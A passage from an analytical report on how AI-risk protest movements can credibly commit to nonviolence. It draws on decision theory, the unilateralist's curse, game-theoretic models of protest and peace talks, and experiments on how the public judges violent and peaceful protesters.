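The critics' figure of 8,000 lives counts only the possible gain. Suppose that an attack has a probability *q* of lowering the risk of extinction by *a*, and otherwise raises it by *b*, perhaps by discrediting the people who were working on a treaty. If *S* is the number of lives at stake and *H* is the direct harm of the attack, also measured in lives, the expected number of lives saved is

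*S* × [*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*] − *H*

The stakes multiply the possible loss as well as the possible gain. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes the same point: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Suppose, for example, that *q* is 10%, *a* is one percentage point and *b* is half a point. The attack then raises the risk by 0.35 points on average, which means an expected 28 million more deaths when 8 billion lives are at stake.

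If the attacker thinks *q* is higher, say 40%, and the other numbers are unchanged, the formula makes the attack appear to save 8 million lives. In ordinary life, the harm to the victim is enough to rule out violence with a speculative benefit. Here *H* is tiny beside *S*, so the decision depends almost entirely on *q*, and the attacker cannot test his estimate of *q* beforehand.

Yudkowsky compares the would-be attacker to a parent whose child has cancer. Killing puppies won't cure the cancer, however sure the parent is of the diagnosis. A commenter objected that attackers don't think like this, because they believe their target is helping to cause the disease. The comparison is a good reply to people who assume that a sufficiently terrible act must achieve something, but someone with a theory of how the attack would help needs to hear why it is unlikely to.

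A movement also contains many people who might make this estimate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can act alone. Each person estimates the value of the action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the probability that at least one of them does is

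1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 20 people each have a 5% chance of making the mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. With 1,000 people who each have a one-in-1,000 chance, the figure is still 63%. To bring it below 5% in a movement of that size, each member's chance would have to be about one in 20,000. The risk is this high even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The problem resembles an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

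People who know about the curse can correct for it. Someone who finds that he alone favours an action should take the others' reluctance as evidence that he has overestimated its value. In one of the paper's examples, where people's errors vary as much as the true value does, the best rule for two people is for each to act only if his estimate of the value is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. For four people the threshold is 1. Since few people could do this calculation, Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to laws, customs or a majority vote, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A member of a risk-focused movement could follow that advice without giving up any belief about AI, including the belief that an attack would help.

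One objection is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a vote among a wider public might have supported Ellsberg. Someone planning an attack could hardly expect the public to vote for it.

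The formula assumes that people err independently, but members of a movement read the same essays and talk to each other, which makes a lone error less likely and a shared one more likely. The formula also assumes that an attack would do harm, so it won't persuade someone who thinks the majority holds back only out of timidity. Even so, it gives leaders a reason to forbid violence outright instead of leaving the decision to each member. The same reasoning counts against AI companies, since the developer most optimistic about safety may take a risk on behalf of everyone. A movement that uses this argument against developers can't consistently exempt its own members.

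### Keeping a promise when breaking it seems useful

These arguments don't cover a member who is right that breaking the promise would do some good. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to keep an agreement even then. As Darwall explains in *Rational Agent*, Gauthier thought that the rule of always maximizing one's own utility defeats itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Nobody will make agreements with people known to break them whenever they would gain by it. Gauthier's alternative, constrained maximization, is to keep mutually beneficial agreements with people who can be expected to do the same.

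A movement might have an informal understanding with officials that legislators will hear its case and the police will leave its marches alone as long as it stays peaceful. Officials would never agree to this if they expected the movement to attack as soon as its bill failed. A movement of constrained maximizers could reach such an understanding and would stay peaceful after the bill failed.

This account helps explain why trustworthy groups do well, but a desperate member could find reasons why it doesn't apply to her. She might say that AI companies have already broken any understanding by endangering everyone, so she owes them nothing. She might also say that she no longer benefits from the bargain. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defends keeping an assurance when the person who gave it still expects to do better than if she had never given it. If the treaty has failed and extinction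 looks certain, she may conclude that she gained nothing by promising, and Gauthier's test would then release her from the promise in the situation that outsiders fear most.

Someone who fears extinction might also be unable to make the promise sincerely. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and because you know this tonight, you will find it hard to form the intention. A group that is nonviolent only for strategic reasons is in a similar position when it wants trust now in return for an intention to stay peaceful later, when it may see no reason to.

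Kavka rules out easy solutions, such as signing a contract to give all your money to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin. But movements can use such devices, which is one reason to take bonds and outside monitors seriously. Kavka also mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise. They could earn the million dollars, and a group of such people could sincerely promise nonviolence.

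In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) describes a way of making decisions for people who judge acts by their results. When he considers an action, he pretends that choosing it will cause everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it. Someone planning a secret attack would then have to consider that, if everyone had known in advance, legislators would have refused to meet her and moderates would not have joined her group. Christiano adds that secrecy helps less than it seems, because people have reason to react about ten times as strongly to bad behaviour they had a 5% chance of detecting as to bad behaviour they had a 50% chance of detecting.

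Christiano treats breaking a promise as one harm to weigh against others, and does not claim that he would always keep his word. Someone who reasons this way and gives promises great weight would be very reliable in ordinary politics. But if she believes that everyone will die unless she breaks a promise, that weight might not be enough to stop her.

Yudkowsky makes a different argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that evolution may have shaped people to feel that they are seizing power for the good of the tribe when they are serving themselves. If so, a strong feeling that some murder would benefit everyone is poor evidence that it would. He concludes that people should follow a rule against murdering for the good of the tribe, even when the murder seems certain to help. According to a commenter on his 2026 essay, when people asked whether terrorism would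 be worthwhile if it could stop AI, Yudkowsky denied having said so and linked to the 2008 piece. This is a further reason to doubt Tan's description of Yudkowsky's restraint as merely strategic.

Yudkowsky still justifies the rule by its consequences. He calls this "reflective consequentialism", and he would not object to a reliable, incorruptible machine killing one person to save five if there were no better option. A critic might also ask why someone who distrusts his own judgement about murder should trust it about extinction. One answer is that voters can reject an unnecessary treaty, and a later government can repeal it, but nobody can undo a killing.

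Scott Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, extends the case for firm rules to people with good judgement. A brilliant forecaster might correctly foresee that a particular assassination would lead to better government. But far more people wrongly believe they are brilliant forecasters, so a ban on assassination is stable only if the real ones obey it too. Alexander admits that such rules are harder to apply when others have stopped following them. Someone eager to break a norm can treat any violation by the other side as proof that it no longer holds, and Alexander doubts that anything except common sense can prevent this.

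### Why outsiders trust a prohibition more

The simplest reply to the critics is that murder is wrong. Mowshowitz writes of political violence, "It would be immoral even if it were effective." A person who believes this can accept the warning about AI and still refuse to take part in an attack, even if she admits she can't refute every clever argument for one.

Outsiders have good reason to prefer this reply, because they can rely on it without predicting what she will think an attack could achieve after the next defeat. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* gives an everyday parallel: people more readily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect his reputation. The second person may be just as honest this year, but his honesty depends on whether he expects to be caught lying.

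A prohibition may still leave room for self-defence, which is where the critics' argument began. Self-defence usually requires that the danger is imminent and that the force is necessary and proportionate. An attack on a developer is not necessary while lawful methods remain open, or if it would not remove the danger. But these are factual judgements, and a desperate person might make them differently. A group can rule out this exception by stating that it rejects private violence against developers even as self-defence, and even if it would work.

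A group willing to use violence could also say that it forbids violence. People therefore have to believe that the group means its prohibition before they find it more reassuring than a calculation about whether violence would work.

The reply that violence would not work troubles even some people who agree with it. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suggested that listeners expect to hear that terrorism is wrong, and when they get a long argument about effectiveness instead, they notice that the speaker has left the moral rules they know. They may not be able to follow the argument or guess where the next one will lead. The commenter thought that ordinary morality might have a deeper justification in extreme situations, because people still need to be able to trust each other then, but was not confident. Another commenter worried that the essay sometimes implies that violence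 achieves nothing, when the defensible claim is that it does worse than peaceful methods. A reader who thinks of one counterexample might then reject the whole case.

Mowshowitz defends the advocates who argue that violence doesn't work. He says they focus on this point because it is less obvious than the immorality of violence, which nearly everyone already accepts. If they don't add that they would refuse to commit murder even if it worked, he thinks it is absurd to conclude that they would commit it.

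He is right that this is no evidence of bad intent. But the two replies suit different listeners. Someone considering an attack probably already thinks morality is on his side, and may listen only to the argument that he would fail. An official or a company employee wants to know what the group would do if it thought the attack would succeed. Movements should therefore give both replies, and put the prohibition first in public statements.

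### Repeated failure and a believed deadline

People can make a promise for good reasons and later lose those reasons. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) cites a report that the Stop AI founder who abandoned the group's commitment to nonviolence had said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Yao's draft paper *Protest tactics and organizational structure* (2024) models how a whole movement might reach that point.

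In Yao's model, a movement is trying to overthrow a regime of unknown strength. A protest can succeed only if its power exceeds that strength. Peaceful protest is very powerful when everyone turns out and very weak when few do, while the power of violence depends less on numbers. People join if the personal sacrifice of taking part is smaller than the probability that the protest will succeed. Each failure suggests that the regime is strong, which makes people less willing to join the next protest.

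In a simplified version, the movement has two attempts and the power of violence is fixed. A planner who cares only about success never chooses violence first, however powerful it is, because a failed violent attempt discourages the crowds that a later peaceful protest would need. A failed peaceful protest, by contrast, leaves violence as powerful as before.

Yao's illustrative numbers show how much the order can matter. The regime's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and a peaceful protest with full turnout has a power of 1.5. If violence has a power of 1, a single violent attempt succeeds half the time and a single peaceful one about 28% of the time. Yet starting peacefully and keeping violence in reserve gives an overall chance of success of about 58%, compared with about 50% for starting with violence.

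Anyone relying on a strategic promise of nonviolence has reason to worry, because a movement that starts out peaceful may be following the best plan for a group willing to turn violent later. Suppose its first protest had a power of 0.5 and failed. Violence would then have about a 33% chance of success, compared with only about 13% for another peaceful protest.

But failure can also teach a movement that violence is futile. If violence has a power of 1 and a peaceful protest with more power than that fails, the regime must be too strong for violence, and only a larger peaceful protest has any chance. Yao concludes that a discouraged movement may return to peaceful methods and hope that luck brings out a crowd. Yudkowsky's claim about AI amounts to saying that private violence has too little power to stop the industry. Members who accept this have no reason to turn violent, however many defeats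 they suffer.

The model leaves out morality, and its simplified version assumes that violence never backfires. Its protesters also face a single regime, not an industry spread over many countries. Yao's fuller version, which is still unfinished, adds a reason for restraint. Those who took part in the last protest choose the next tactic, so people who will only join peaceful protests lose their role if the movement turns violent. They may therefore vote to stay peaceful even when they think violence has a better chance of success. A movement that recruits such people and gives them control of its tactics has some protection against turning violent when its members are disappointed.

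Believing in a deadline weakens the reason to stay nonviolent. In Yao's two-attempt example, the planner avoids violence at first to protect the next peaceful protest, but that reason is gone on the last attempt because no protest will follow. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether humanity's prospects would fall noticeably if AI development continued for another seven months. People who answer yes may think they are already on their last attempt.

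Suppose a purely strategic group values its good standing at *T* a month and thinks an attack would be worth *G*. With *n* months left, it stays peaceful as long as *nT* is larger than *G*. If *G* is 12 times *T*, it loses its reason to stay peaceful a year before it expects the world to end. Officials who know the date can work this out and may withdraw their trust early, which reduces *T* and makes the group break its promise sooner.

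An uncertain deadline weakens a promise of nonviolence less than a fixed one. If a group believes that each month carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, it always expects to have about 50 more months, and there is no set date when its restraint would end. Other things being equal, a group that describes the danger as a yearly probability is therefore easier to trust than one that names a year. But no movement should misstate its forecast to seem safer. If it expects catastrophe by a certain date, it can say that its commitment to nonviolence has no expiry date and does not depend on the forecast.

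Fear of a deadline may also lead more members to reconsider their commitment to nonviolence. In a movement of 1,000 people, if each member's chance of wrongly deciding to attack rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the chance that at least one does so rises from 63% to more than 99%. Leaders who announce that time is running out should expect this risk and restate the prohibition on violence each time they give the warning.

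## How a movement controls what its members do

A supporter may break a movement's prohibition on violence even if its leaders sincerely mean it. Suppose a movement has 10,000 supporters and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is 63%, by the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse. If the movement adopts rules that prevent four in five attacks, the chance falls to 18%. Under the same rules, however, the chance of at least one attack is 63% over five years, or in a single year if the movement grows to 50,000 supporters.

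A group can therefore promise to train people, remove those who make threats and warn anyone in danger, but it cannot guarantee that there will be no attacks. If a leader promises that nobody in her movement will ever hurt anyone, she will probably be wrong, even if she does her job well.

An attack by a supporter is still some evidence about a movement's rules. Suppose half of all movements with 10,000 supporters have the better rules. An observer who knows only whether one of these movements had an attack this year should put the chance that it has the better rules at 22% if it did and 69% if it didn't. But a movement of 50,000 with the better rules has attacks as often as a movement of 10,000 without them, so an observer learns more by examining the rules than by counting attacks.

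Leaders also have few ways to enforce their wishes. A political leader outside government "can only exhort, not order" (Bhalla, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2019, *Social Reform as a Path to Political Leadership*). She can, however, stop organising. Gandhi called off his non-cooperation campaign against British rule in India after a crowd killed policemen, although Bhalla and colleagues think the campaign might well have succeeded if he had continued it. Calling off a march disperses a crowd but does not stop a person who plans an attack alone.

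### In-group policing

In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, Fearon and Laitin (1996) give the best-known account of how groups punish their own members for wronging outsiders. They asked why neighbouring ethnic groups live in peace far more often than they fight. In their model, people meet at random and can cheat each other. People know the records of others in their own group but can't tell members of the other group apart, so they can't single out an outsider who cheated them before.

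Peace between groups can hold in two ways. In a "spiral" equilibrium, everyone expects a quarrel between two people to grow into a conflict between their groups, and fear of that conflict deters people from wronging members of the other group. Under in-group policing, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the offender's own group to find and punish him. Peace based on fear is fragile, since one crime or misunderstanding can start the conflict.

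In-group policing, in which a movement acts against its own offenders, would probably serve both sides better than a spiral, in which officials respond to one attack by treating every supporter as a suspect. A movement can't try or imprison anyone, so it has to hand serious cases to the police and deal with lesser ones itself. When it does, officials have to leave the other supporters alone. If they crack down on the whole movement, its leaders get nothing in return for informing on a friend.

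Penalties deter members only if the group is likely enough to find out when someone breaks a rule. Suppose the penalty for breaking a rule is five times as large as what a member gains by breaking it. It deters him only if he thinks the group has more than a 20% chance of catching him. Friends who see him every week might have that good a chance. An outside body with a 2% chance would need a penalty more than 50 times his gain.

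Ethnic groups can control their members more easily than movements can. Their members often live near each other and depend on each other for work, credit and marriage partners, so they notice misconduct and can punish it severely. Many supporters of a modern movement know each other only by their usernames. PauseAI's moderators had only 34 messages from the man accused of attacking Altman's home, and the worst penalty they could impose was the loss of an account. Even heavy penalties may not deter people who expect to die soon, so a movement that warns of catastrophe has to rely more on noticing potential attackers early than on deterring them.

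Detecting attackers early is difficult because they are so rare. Suppose moderators look for a warning sign that 80% of future attackers show and only 1% of other people do. In a movement of 10,000 with one future attacker, they will flag about 100 harmless people and have a one in five chance of missing the attacker. Expelling everyone they flag would be unfair and would teach other members to hide their despair. But a movement of that size can find someone to talk to each of them, and a conversation may reveal whether a person is frightened or making plans.

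### Costly membership

A group that can't watch its members closely may try to choose them more carefully. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) offers an economic explanation of why religious groups with strange and demanding rules often thrive. Members benefit from each other's enthusiasm, but half-hearted members can enjoy this benefit while adding little of their own. The group can't easily measure enthusiasm, but it can see whether people wear distinctive clothes or abstain from alcohol. Rules about such things drive away people with better options elsewhere. They also make life outside the group less attractive to those who stay, who then give the group more of their time. Iannaccone extends the argument to communes, political parties and work groups.

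Real sects differ from other groups in so many ways that it is hard to tell whether the sacrifices themselves have this effect. In an article for Oxford University Press (2013), a team of economists described a laboratory experiment that removed ideology, unusual tastes and close personal ties. Participants could choose to join groups in which the money they kept for themselves earned a lower return. The penalty benefited no one directly, but it tended to keep free-riders out and gave those who joined a reason to put more into the common fund.

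Strict membership requirements select for commitment, but committed people may not have the restraint that a peaceful movement needs. Suppose that 1,000 of a movement's 10,000 supporters are very committed and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of turning violent in a year, while the other 9,000 are casual supporters and each has a 1 in 18,000 chance. Each group would commit an average of one attack every two years. If the movement sets demands that only the committed will meet, the chance that at least one member attacks someone in a given year falls from 63% to 39%. But the average member is now five times as likely to turn violent, and the 9,000 people turned away are as likely to attack as before, with nobody in the movement watching them.

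Some critics go further and say that demanding groups breed extremists. They can cite *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (Berman and Laitin, 2008), which uses Iannaccone's theory to explain why some religious organisations are so effective at violence. A single member who talks to the authorities can ruin an underground organisation, so a group whose members have all proved their loyalty by sacrifice has an advantage. Hamas and Hezbollah, which provide schooling, health care and welfare, carried out deadlier suicide attacks than Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which has a similar theology but did not provide them.

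This evidence supports a narrower claim than the critics make, that strict groups are better at violence once they have chosen it. It doesn't suggest that strictness makes people choose violence, and Berman and Laitin point out that most religious radicals are nonviolent. In *Religious extremism*, Iannaccone and Berman argue that extreme groups have much the same internal logic whether their goals are "good, bad, or deadly". The evidence should still worry a peaceful movement, because in-group policing needs members who will report a friend, and a group that prizes loyalty above everything may have taught them not to.

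Strict groups also lose people who might have become useful. McBride (2015), in *Why churches need free-riders*, argues that people often contribute more the longer they are exposed to a congregation, so a church that tolerates some free-riders for a while may end up larger and stronger. A movement has another reason to keep its casual supporters, because many of them would leave at the first sign of violence, and in Yao's model of protest tactics, people like them vote to keep a movement peaceful.

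A group can still set entry requirements, but this affects which ones it should choose. Requiring people to fast or give up a career selects for commitment. Requiring them to use their real name, provide a reference from a member and attend a course on staying calm is a minor burden for peaceful people but much more awkward for someone planning an attack. The Clamshell Alliance, which opposed a nuclear power station in New Hampshire in the 1970s, required nonviolence training before its occupations.

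### How one attack can wreck trust

A movement with sensible rules can still lose officials' trust after one attack. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, built a game-theoretic model of how extremists cause this loss of trust during peace talks. The model also applies fairly well to a movement trying to negotiate with a government or a company.

Two sides are close to an agreement, and each worries that the other will break it. Extremists on one side attack because they want the talks to fail. The other side can see the attack but not how hard the moderates tried to prevent it, so it has to decide whether the moderates could not stop the extremists or chose not to. If it concludes that they chose not to, it stops trusting them and abandons the agreement.

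Kydd and Walter's main finding is that extremists are most likely to succeed when the other side thinks the moderates are strong. A government that believes the moderates could have prevented an attack will suspect them of allowing it, but it learns little about the intentions of moderates who were too weak to stop one. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. In both rows, the government is initially 70% confident that the moderates are sincere.

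| How the government sees the moderates | Chance of an attack if they are sincere | Chance of an attack if they are not | Belief in their sincerity after an attack | Belief after a quiet period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 60% | 28% | 84% |
| Weak | 50% | 60% | 66% | 74% |

If the government will sign only when it is at least 50% sure, one attack ends the talks with the strong moderates but not with the weak ones. The strong moderates do gain more from a quiet period.

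In *The Strategies of Terrorism*, a later article, Kydd and Walter illustrate the theory with the Israeli–Palestinian peace process. Hamas's attacks coincided with the ratification and implementation of agreements. They especially damaged the peace process after Yasser Arafat won the 1996 Palestinian election, because Israelis now thought he was popular enough to suppress Hamas and had chosen not to. Kydd and Walter interpret the 1979 seizure of American hostages in Tehran the same way. Three days earlier, Iran's relatively moderate prime minister had met the American national security adviser and been photographed shaking his hand.

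A peaceful movement has no armed wing to suppress, and a lone attacker may never have thought about its negotiations. But the model applies even if he didn't mean to disrupt them, because officials find his attack just as hard to interpret. A movement's opponents could also exploit this difficulty by sending someone to provoke violence in its name.

Leaders take a risk when they exaggerate their control over supporters. The claim may win them a meeting with officials, but it makes them look complicit if a supporter later commits an attack. Claiming to have no influence over anyone protects them from blame but gives officials little reason to negotiate with them. Leaders probably do best to say specifically what they control. For example, they could say that they choose who speaks at their rallies and who moderates their forums, but don't know most of the people who read their posts.

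Even an honest effort at control may not convince the other side if they can't observe it. Kydd and Walter therefore recommend monitoring by a third party. If an independent monitor has seen a movement's complaints file before an attack, officials can check whether the leaders ignored a warning, rather than infer from the attack that they did.

### The dilemma of expulsion

Expelling a member who talks of violence shows publicly that the group rejects it. If he later attacks someone, the group can prove that it had already disowned him. But expulsion also separates him from the people who argued with him, and the group loses its best source of information about what he intends. Greenpeace faced this trade-off when it expelled Paul Watson, who went on to found a more militant organisation. PauseAI and Stop AI also faced it when they removed people.

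Expelling a dangerous member may protect a group's reputation but make the public less safe. Suppose a member has a 1% chance of attacking someone if he stays among friends who disagree with him and a 2% chance if the group expels him. Expelling him would double the danger, even though the group would bear less of the blame. Now suppose he is also persuasive, and his staying would raise the chance that each of five other members commits an attack by 0.3 percentage points. Keeping him would then lead to an average of 2.5 attacks per hundred such cases, compared with 2 if he were expelled. The right decision depends on whether the group influences him more than he influences the group, and the people who know him are best placed to judge that.

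An expelled member may also take others with him and start a rival group. Kydd and Walter describe outbidding, in which groups compete for supporters who don't know which group will defend their interests most firmly. A group can then use violence to show that it hasn't sold out, even if the attack achieves nothing against the opponent. When Peru returned to elected government in 1980, the Shining Path took up arms partly to distinguish itself from other left-wing groups that had entered elections. Governments can make outbidding less attractive by giving peaceful groups some of what they ask for, so that supporters can see that restraint gets results.

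A group can expel someone from its protests, planning meetings and public roles while a friend or counsellor keeps in touch with him. This contact makes the expulsion less clear-cut, and a reporter who learns of it may not accept the group's reason. The group can reduce that risk by writing the policy down in advance and recording each contact. It should not use this arrangement for someone who has assaulted a person or made a specific threat, because the police and the possible victim need to know about him straight away.

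Expelling a popular organiser before he has hurt anyone is better evidence of a movement's commitment to nonviolence than disowning him after an attack, when the group is under pressure from press coverage.

### What repeated failure does to supporters

A long run of defeats might make a movement's supporters more likely to turn violent. Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*, simulated how people respond to defeat, based on nine experiments with 1,663 participants. The participants imagined taking part in a protest and then learned whether their movement had succeeded. Those whose movement had failed were more likely to stop identifying with it, and also more likely to endorse radical tactics.

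The main simulations had 1,000 artificial protesters, linked in a network like those on social media. All of them began with conventional tactics. In each of 10,000 rounds, an authority announced whether the protest had succeeded. Protesters could reinterpret a failure as a success, either on their own or because enough of their contacts saw it that way. For example, a protester might decide that a lost vote had at least built a coalition. Each protester then chose whether to keep protesting and whether to use conventional or radical tactics. The results were averaged over 20 runs of each simulation.

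When the authority announced failure only 20% of the time and protesters reinterpreted failures easily, the movement stayed moderate. By the end, 48% were inactive but favoured conventional methods, 14% were protesting conventionally, and 31% were active and switching between conventional and radical tactics. When the authority announced failure 80% of the time and protesters found it hard to reinterpret failures, 79% became inactive but favoured radical tactics, and 14% went on protesting conventionally. When the researchers varied the rate of failure and how easily individuals reinterpreted it, active and consistently radical protesters never made up more than 4% of the population.

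Thomas and colleagues count any unusual action that the authorities disapprove of as radical, including civil disobedience, so the 79% may include people who would sit down in a road but not commit violence. They compare such a population to dry tinder and suggest that it could suddenly revolt, but this is their interpretation, because the simulation includes no event that could set off a revolt.

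The small number of active radicals is not very reassuring either, because 4% of a movement of 10,000 is 400 people, and one person can carry out an attack. The inactive majority is also hard for the group to police, because moderators and friends know least about people who have stopped coming to meetings but have come to favour radical tactics.

Protesters who could reinterpret failure mostly kept to conventional methods, even when the authority repeatedly announced that they had failed. Leaders can help members reinterpret failure by pointing to real progress, such as a legislative hearing or a new ally. This is harder in a movement whose members believe, as Yudkowsky does, that only a worldwide halt will save anyone, because they may dismiss anything short of a treaty as failure. Leaders who hold this view can still count steps towards a treaty as progress, provided they don't invent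 successes that members will later see through.

### Comparing the tools

Groups mostly use seven tools to keep their members peaceful, and these differ in which people they affect.

| Tool | People it affects | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Applicants for roles or risky protests | Keeps strangers away from plans and positions of trust | Many future attackers have a clean record |
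| Training | People who join a protest | Lets them practise staying calm under provocation | Lone attackers need not attend |
| Code of conduct | Everyone who signs it | Gives leaders clear grounds for removing someone | Anyone can sign |
| Marshals | Crowds at a protest | Calm or separate people on the spot | No use against an attack elsewhere |
| Moderation | People who post in the group's forums | Finds threats early and answers them | People can move to private channels |
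| Expulsion | Known members | Ends the group's support for someone | Cuts off friends and information |
| Warnings to outsiders | Possible victims and the police | Can protect people after other tools have failed | False alarms harm innocent people |

Training and marshals work well against the scuffles and broken windows that can discredit a march, but they do almost nothing to stop a supporter who has never attended a march and is planning an attack at home. To stop such a person, the group has to depend on moderators, friends and warnings. A group that worries mainly about lone attackers might do better to pay for another experienced moderator than to train more marshals.

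Preventing four in five attacks, as in the example at the start, would be hard with any one tool. Three tools that each stopped 40% of attacks would together stop about 78% if they worked independently. The actual share would probably be lower, because a person who avoids vetting is likely to avoid training and moderated forums too. A fourth tool aimed at active members may therefore add little, but a way for relatives and former members to raise concerns could reach people the other tools miss.

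Outsiders can easily check only some of these tools. Reporters can see marshals and read a code of conduct, but moderation and expulsion usually happen in private. A group can publish the number of complaints it received, how quickly it answered them and how many people it removed, without naming anyone. A high number of complaints could mean either that the group attracts dangerous people or that members trust it enough to report them. An auditor could tell which by reading a sample of the cases.

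Reporting threats takes the most preparation, because the people who first hear a threat are often friends of the person who made it and will want to believe he was joking. A group can decide in advance what counts as a threat, who must hear about it within the hour and who will call the police. It can also require two people to review less urgent cases, so that one member can't use a report to settle a quarrel. If someone makes a specific threat against a named person, the group should call the police before reviewing the case.

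## Experiments and surveys on how the public judges protesters

Few people will read a movement's complaints file or watch its moderators deal with a threat. Most of the public judges protesters from news reports, and researchers imitate this in experiments. They write several versions of a report about a protest, randomly assign each reader one version, and ask what the reader thinks of the protesters. If the groups answer differently, the differences between the versions are the likely reason.

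Most of these experiments measure whether people support a group, not whether they believe its promise of nonviolence. A person can oppose a group and still be sure that it will never hurt anyone. But support affects credibility indirectly, because a group that would lose public support by turning violent has a reason to keep its promise.

### How much support violence loses

Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) combined the results of 16 studies with 4,598 participants. People outside a conflict supported movements that used nonviolent strategies more than those that used violent ones. The difference was small to moderate, at 0.25 standard deviations. If you randomly picked one person who had read about a nonviolent movement and one who had read about a violent movement, the first would be more supportive about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if tactics made no difference.

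This comparison can't show whether nonviolence wins support or violence loses it, but some of the studies also had a control group, which can. Compared with the control groups, nonviolence increased people's willingness to help by 0.17 standard deviations, although this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Violence reduced it by only 0.03. Most experiments in this field have no control group, so these estimates are less certain than the main one, and violence may still do modest harm. But the estimates give little support to the common claim that violence drives away people who would otherwise have helped.

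Orazani and colleagues also found that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Journals tend to prefer clear results, so someone who read only published studies would overestimate the advantage of nonviolence. Including unpublished studies reduces this bias but probably doesn't remove it, because nobody can find every abandoned study. The true difference may well be smaller than 0.25.

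Averages can also hide large differences between movements. *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports an online experiment with 800 people of varied political views. Its scenario was based on clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia, and Berkeley, California. When the anti-racists used violence, participants thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less. Some participants became more supportive of the white nationalists. Violence by the white nationalists did not change participants' opinions of them because, as Stanford News (2018) reported, participants already considered them extremely unreasonable.

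A good reputation therefore works rather like the refundable deposit in Quek's experiment, because a group the public respects has much more to lose by turning violent than one it already despises. If companies and officials convince the public that peaceful critics are dangerous extremists, they take away one of the critics' reasons to stay peaceful.

Feinberg and Willer later ran six more experiments with Chloe Kovacheff, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme protests made people identify less with the cause, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers defined extreme protests as ones that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Orazani and colleagues counted blocking a road as nonviolent. So a group that blocks roads can't assume that the public will reward it for nonviolence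 just because nobody gets hurt.

People seem to prefer nonviolence mainly for moral reasons. Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports an experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries in autumn 2019. Nonviolent tactics strongly increased support for a movement, and most of the increase came from a belief that nonviolence is right rather than that it works. This is some indirect evidence that movements should put the moral prohibition on violence first when they address the public. It is indirect because participants judged a movement's tactics, not the reasons its leaders gave for them.

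The public may object less to violence when peaceful methods have failed. *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement’s Use of Violence*, by Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, reports four experiments with about 450 to 470 participants each. In the first three, which concerned invented movements in Bhutan and the United Kingdom, participants were more willing to support violence if they read that the movement had first tried nonviolence without success.

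This is a problem for anyone who relies on public disapproval to hold a movement to its promise. Yao's model and the simulations by Thomas and colleagues suggest that members are most likely to consider violence after repeated defeats. If outsiders become more forgiving at the same time, the penalty for breaking the promise shrinks when it is most needed. A deposit held by a neutral party avoids this problem because its value doesn't depend on public opinion. Still, people may excuse violence in an imaginary dispute in Bhutan more easily than an attack in their own city.

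### How a radical flank affects its moderate neighbours

A movement's radical flank may reduce support for a peaceful group, if the public blames the group for the flank's conduct, or increase it, if the group seems more reasonable by comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested these possibilities in two experiments with 2,772 participants in total.

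In the first experiment, participants read about two animal rights groups. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The researchers also varied whether the first group wanted better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. Every participant then read the same description of the second group, which held peaceful demonstrations with songs and speeches.

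In an experiment on the animal rights movement, average support for a peaceful group was 5.25 when another group used radical tactics and 5.01 when the other group used moderate ones. An experiment on the climate movement had a similar result, and in both cases the gain was about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal rights experiment, support for the other group itself was 2.99 with radical tactics and 3.94 with moderate ones, a loss about four times as large as the peaceful group's gain. How much the other group demanded made no clear difference to support for the peaceful group.

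Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to contrast, because participants thought the peaceful group's methods were less radical after reading about harsher ones. They acknowledge that their design favours this result because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. With a longer gap, participants' dislike of the first group might have affected their opinion of the second.

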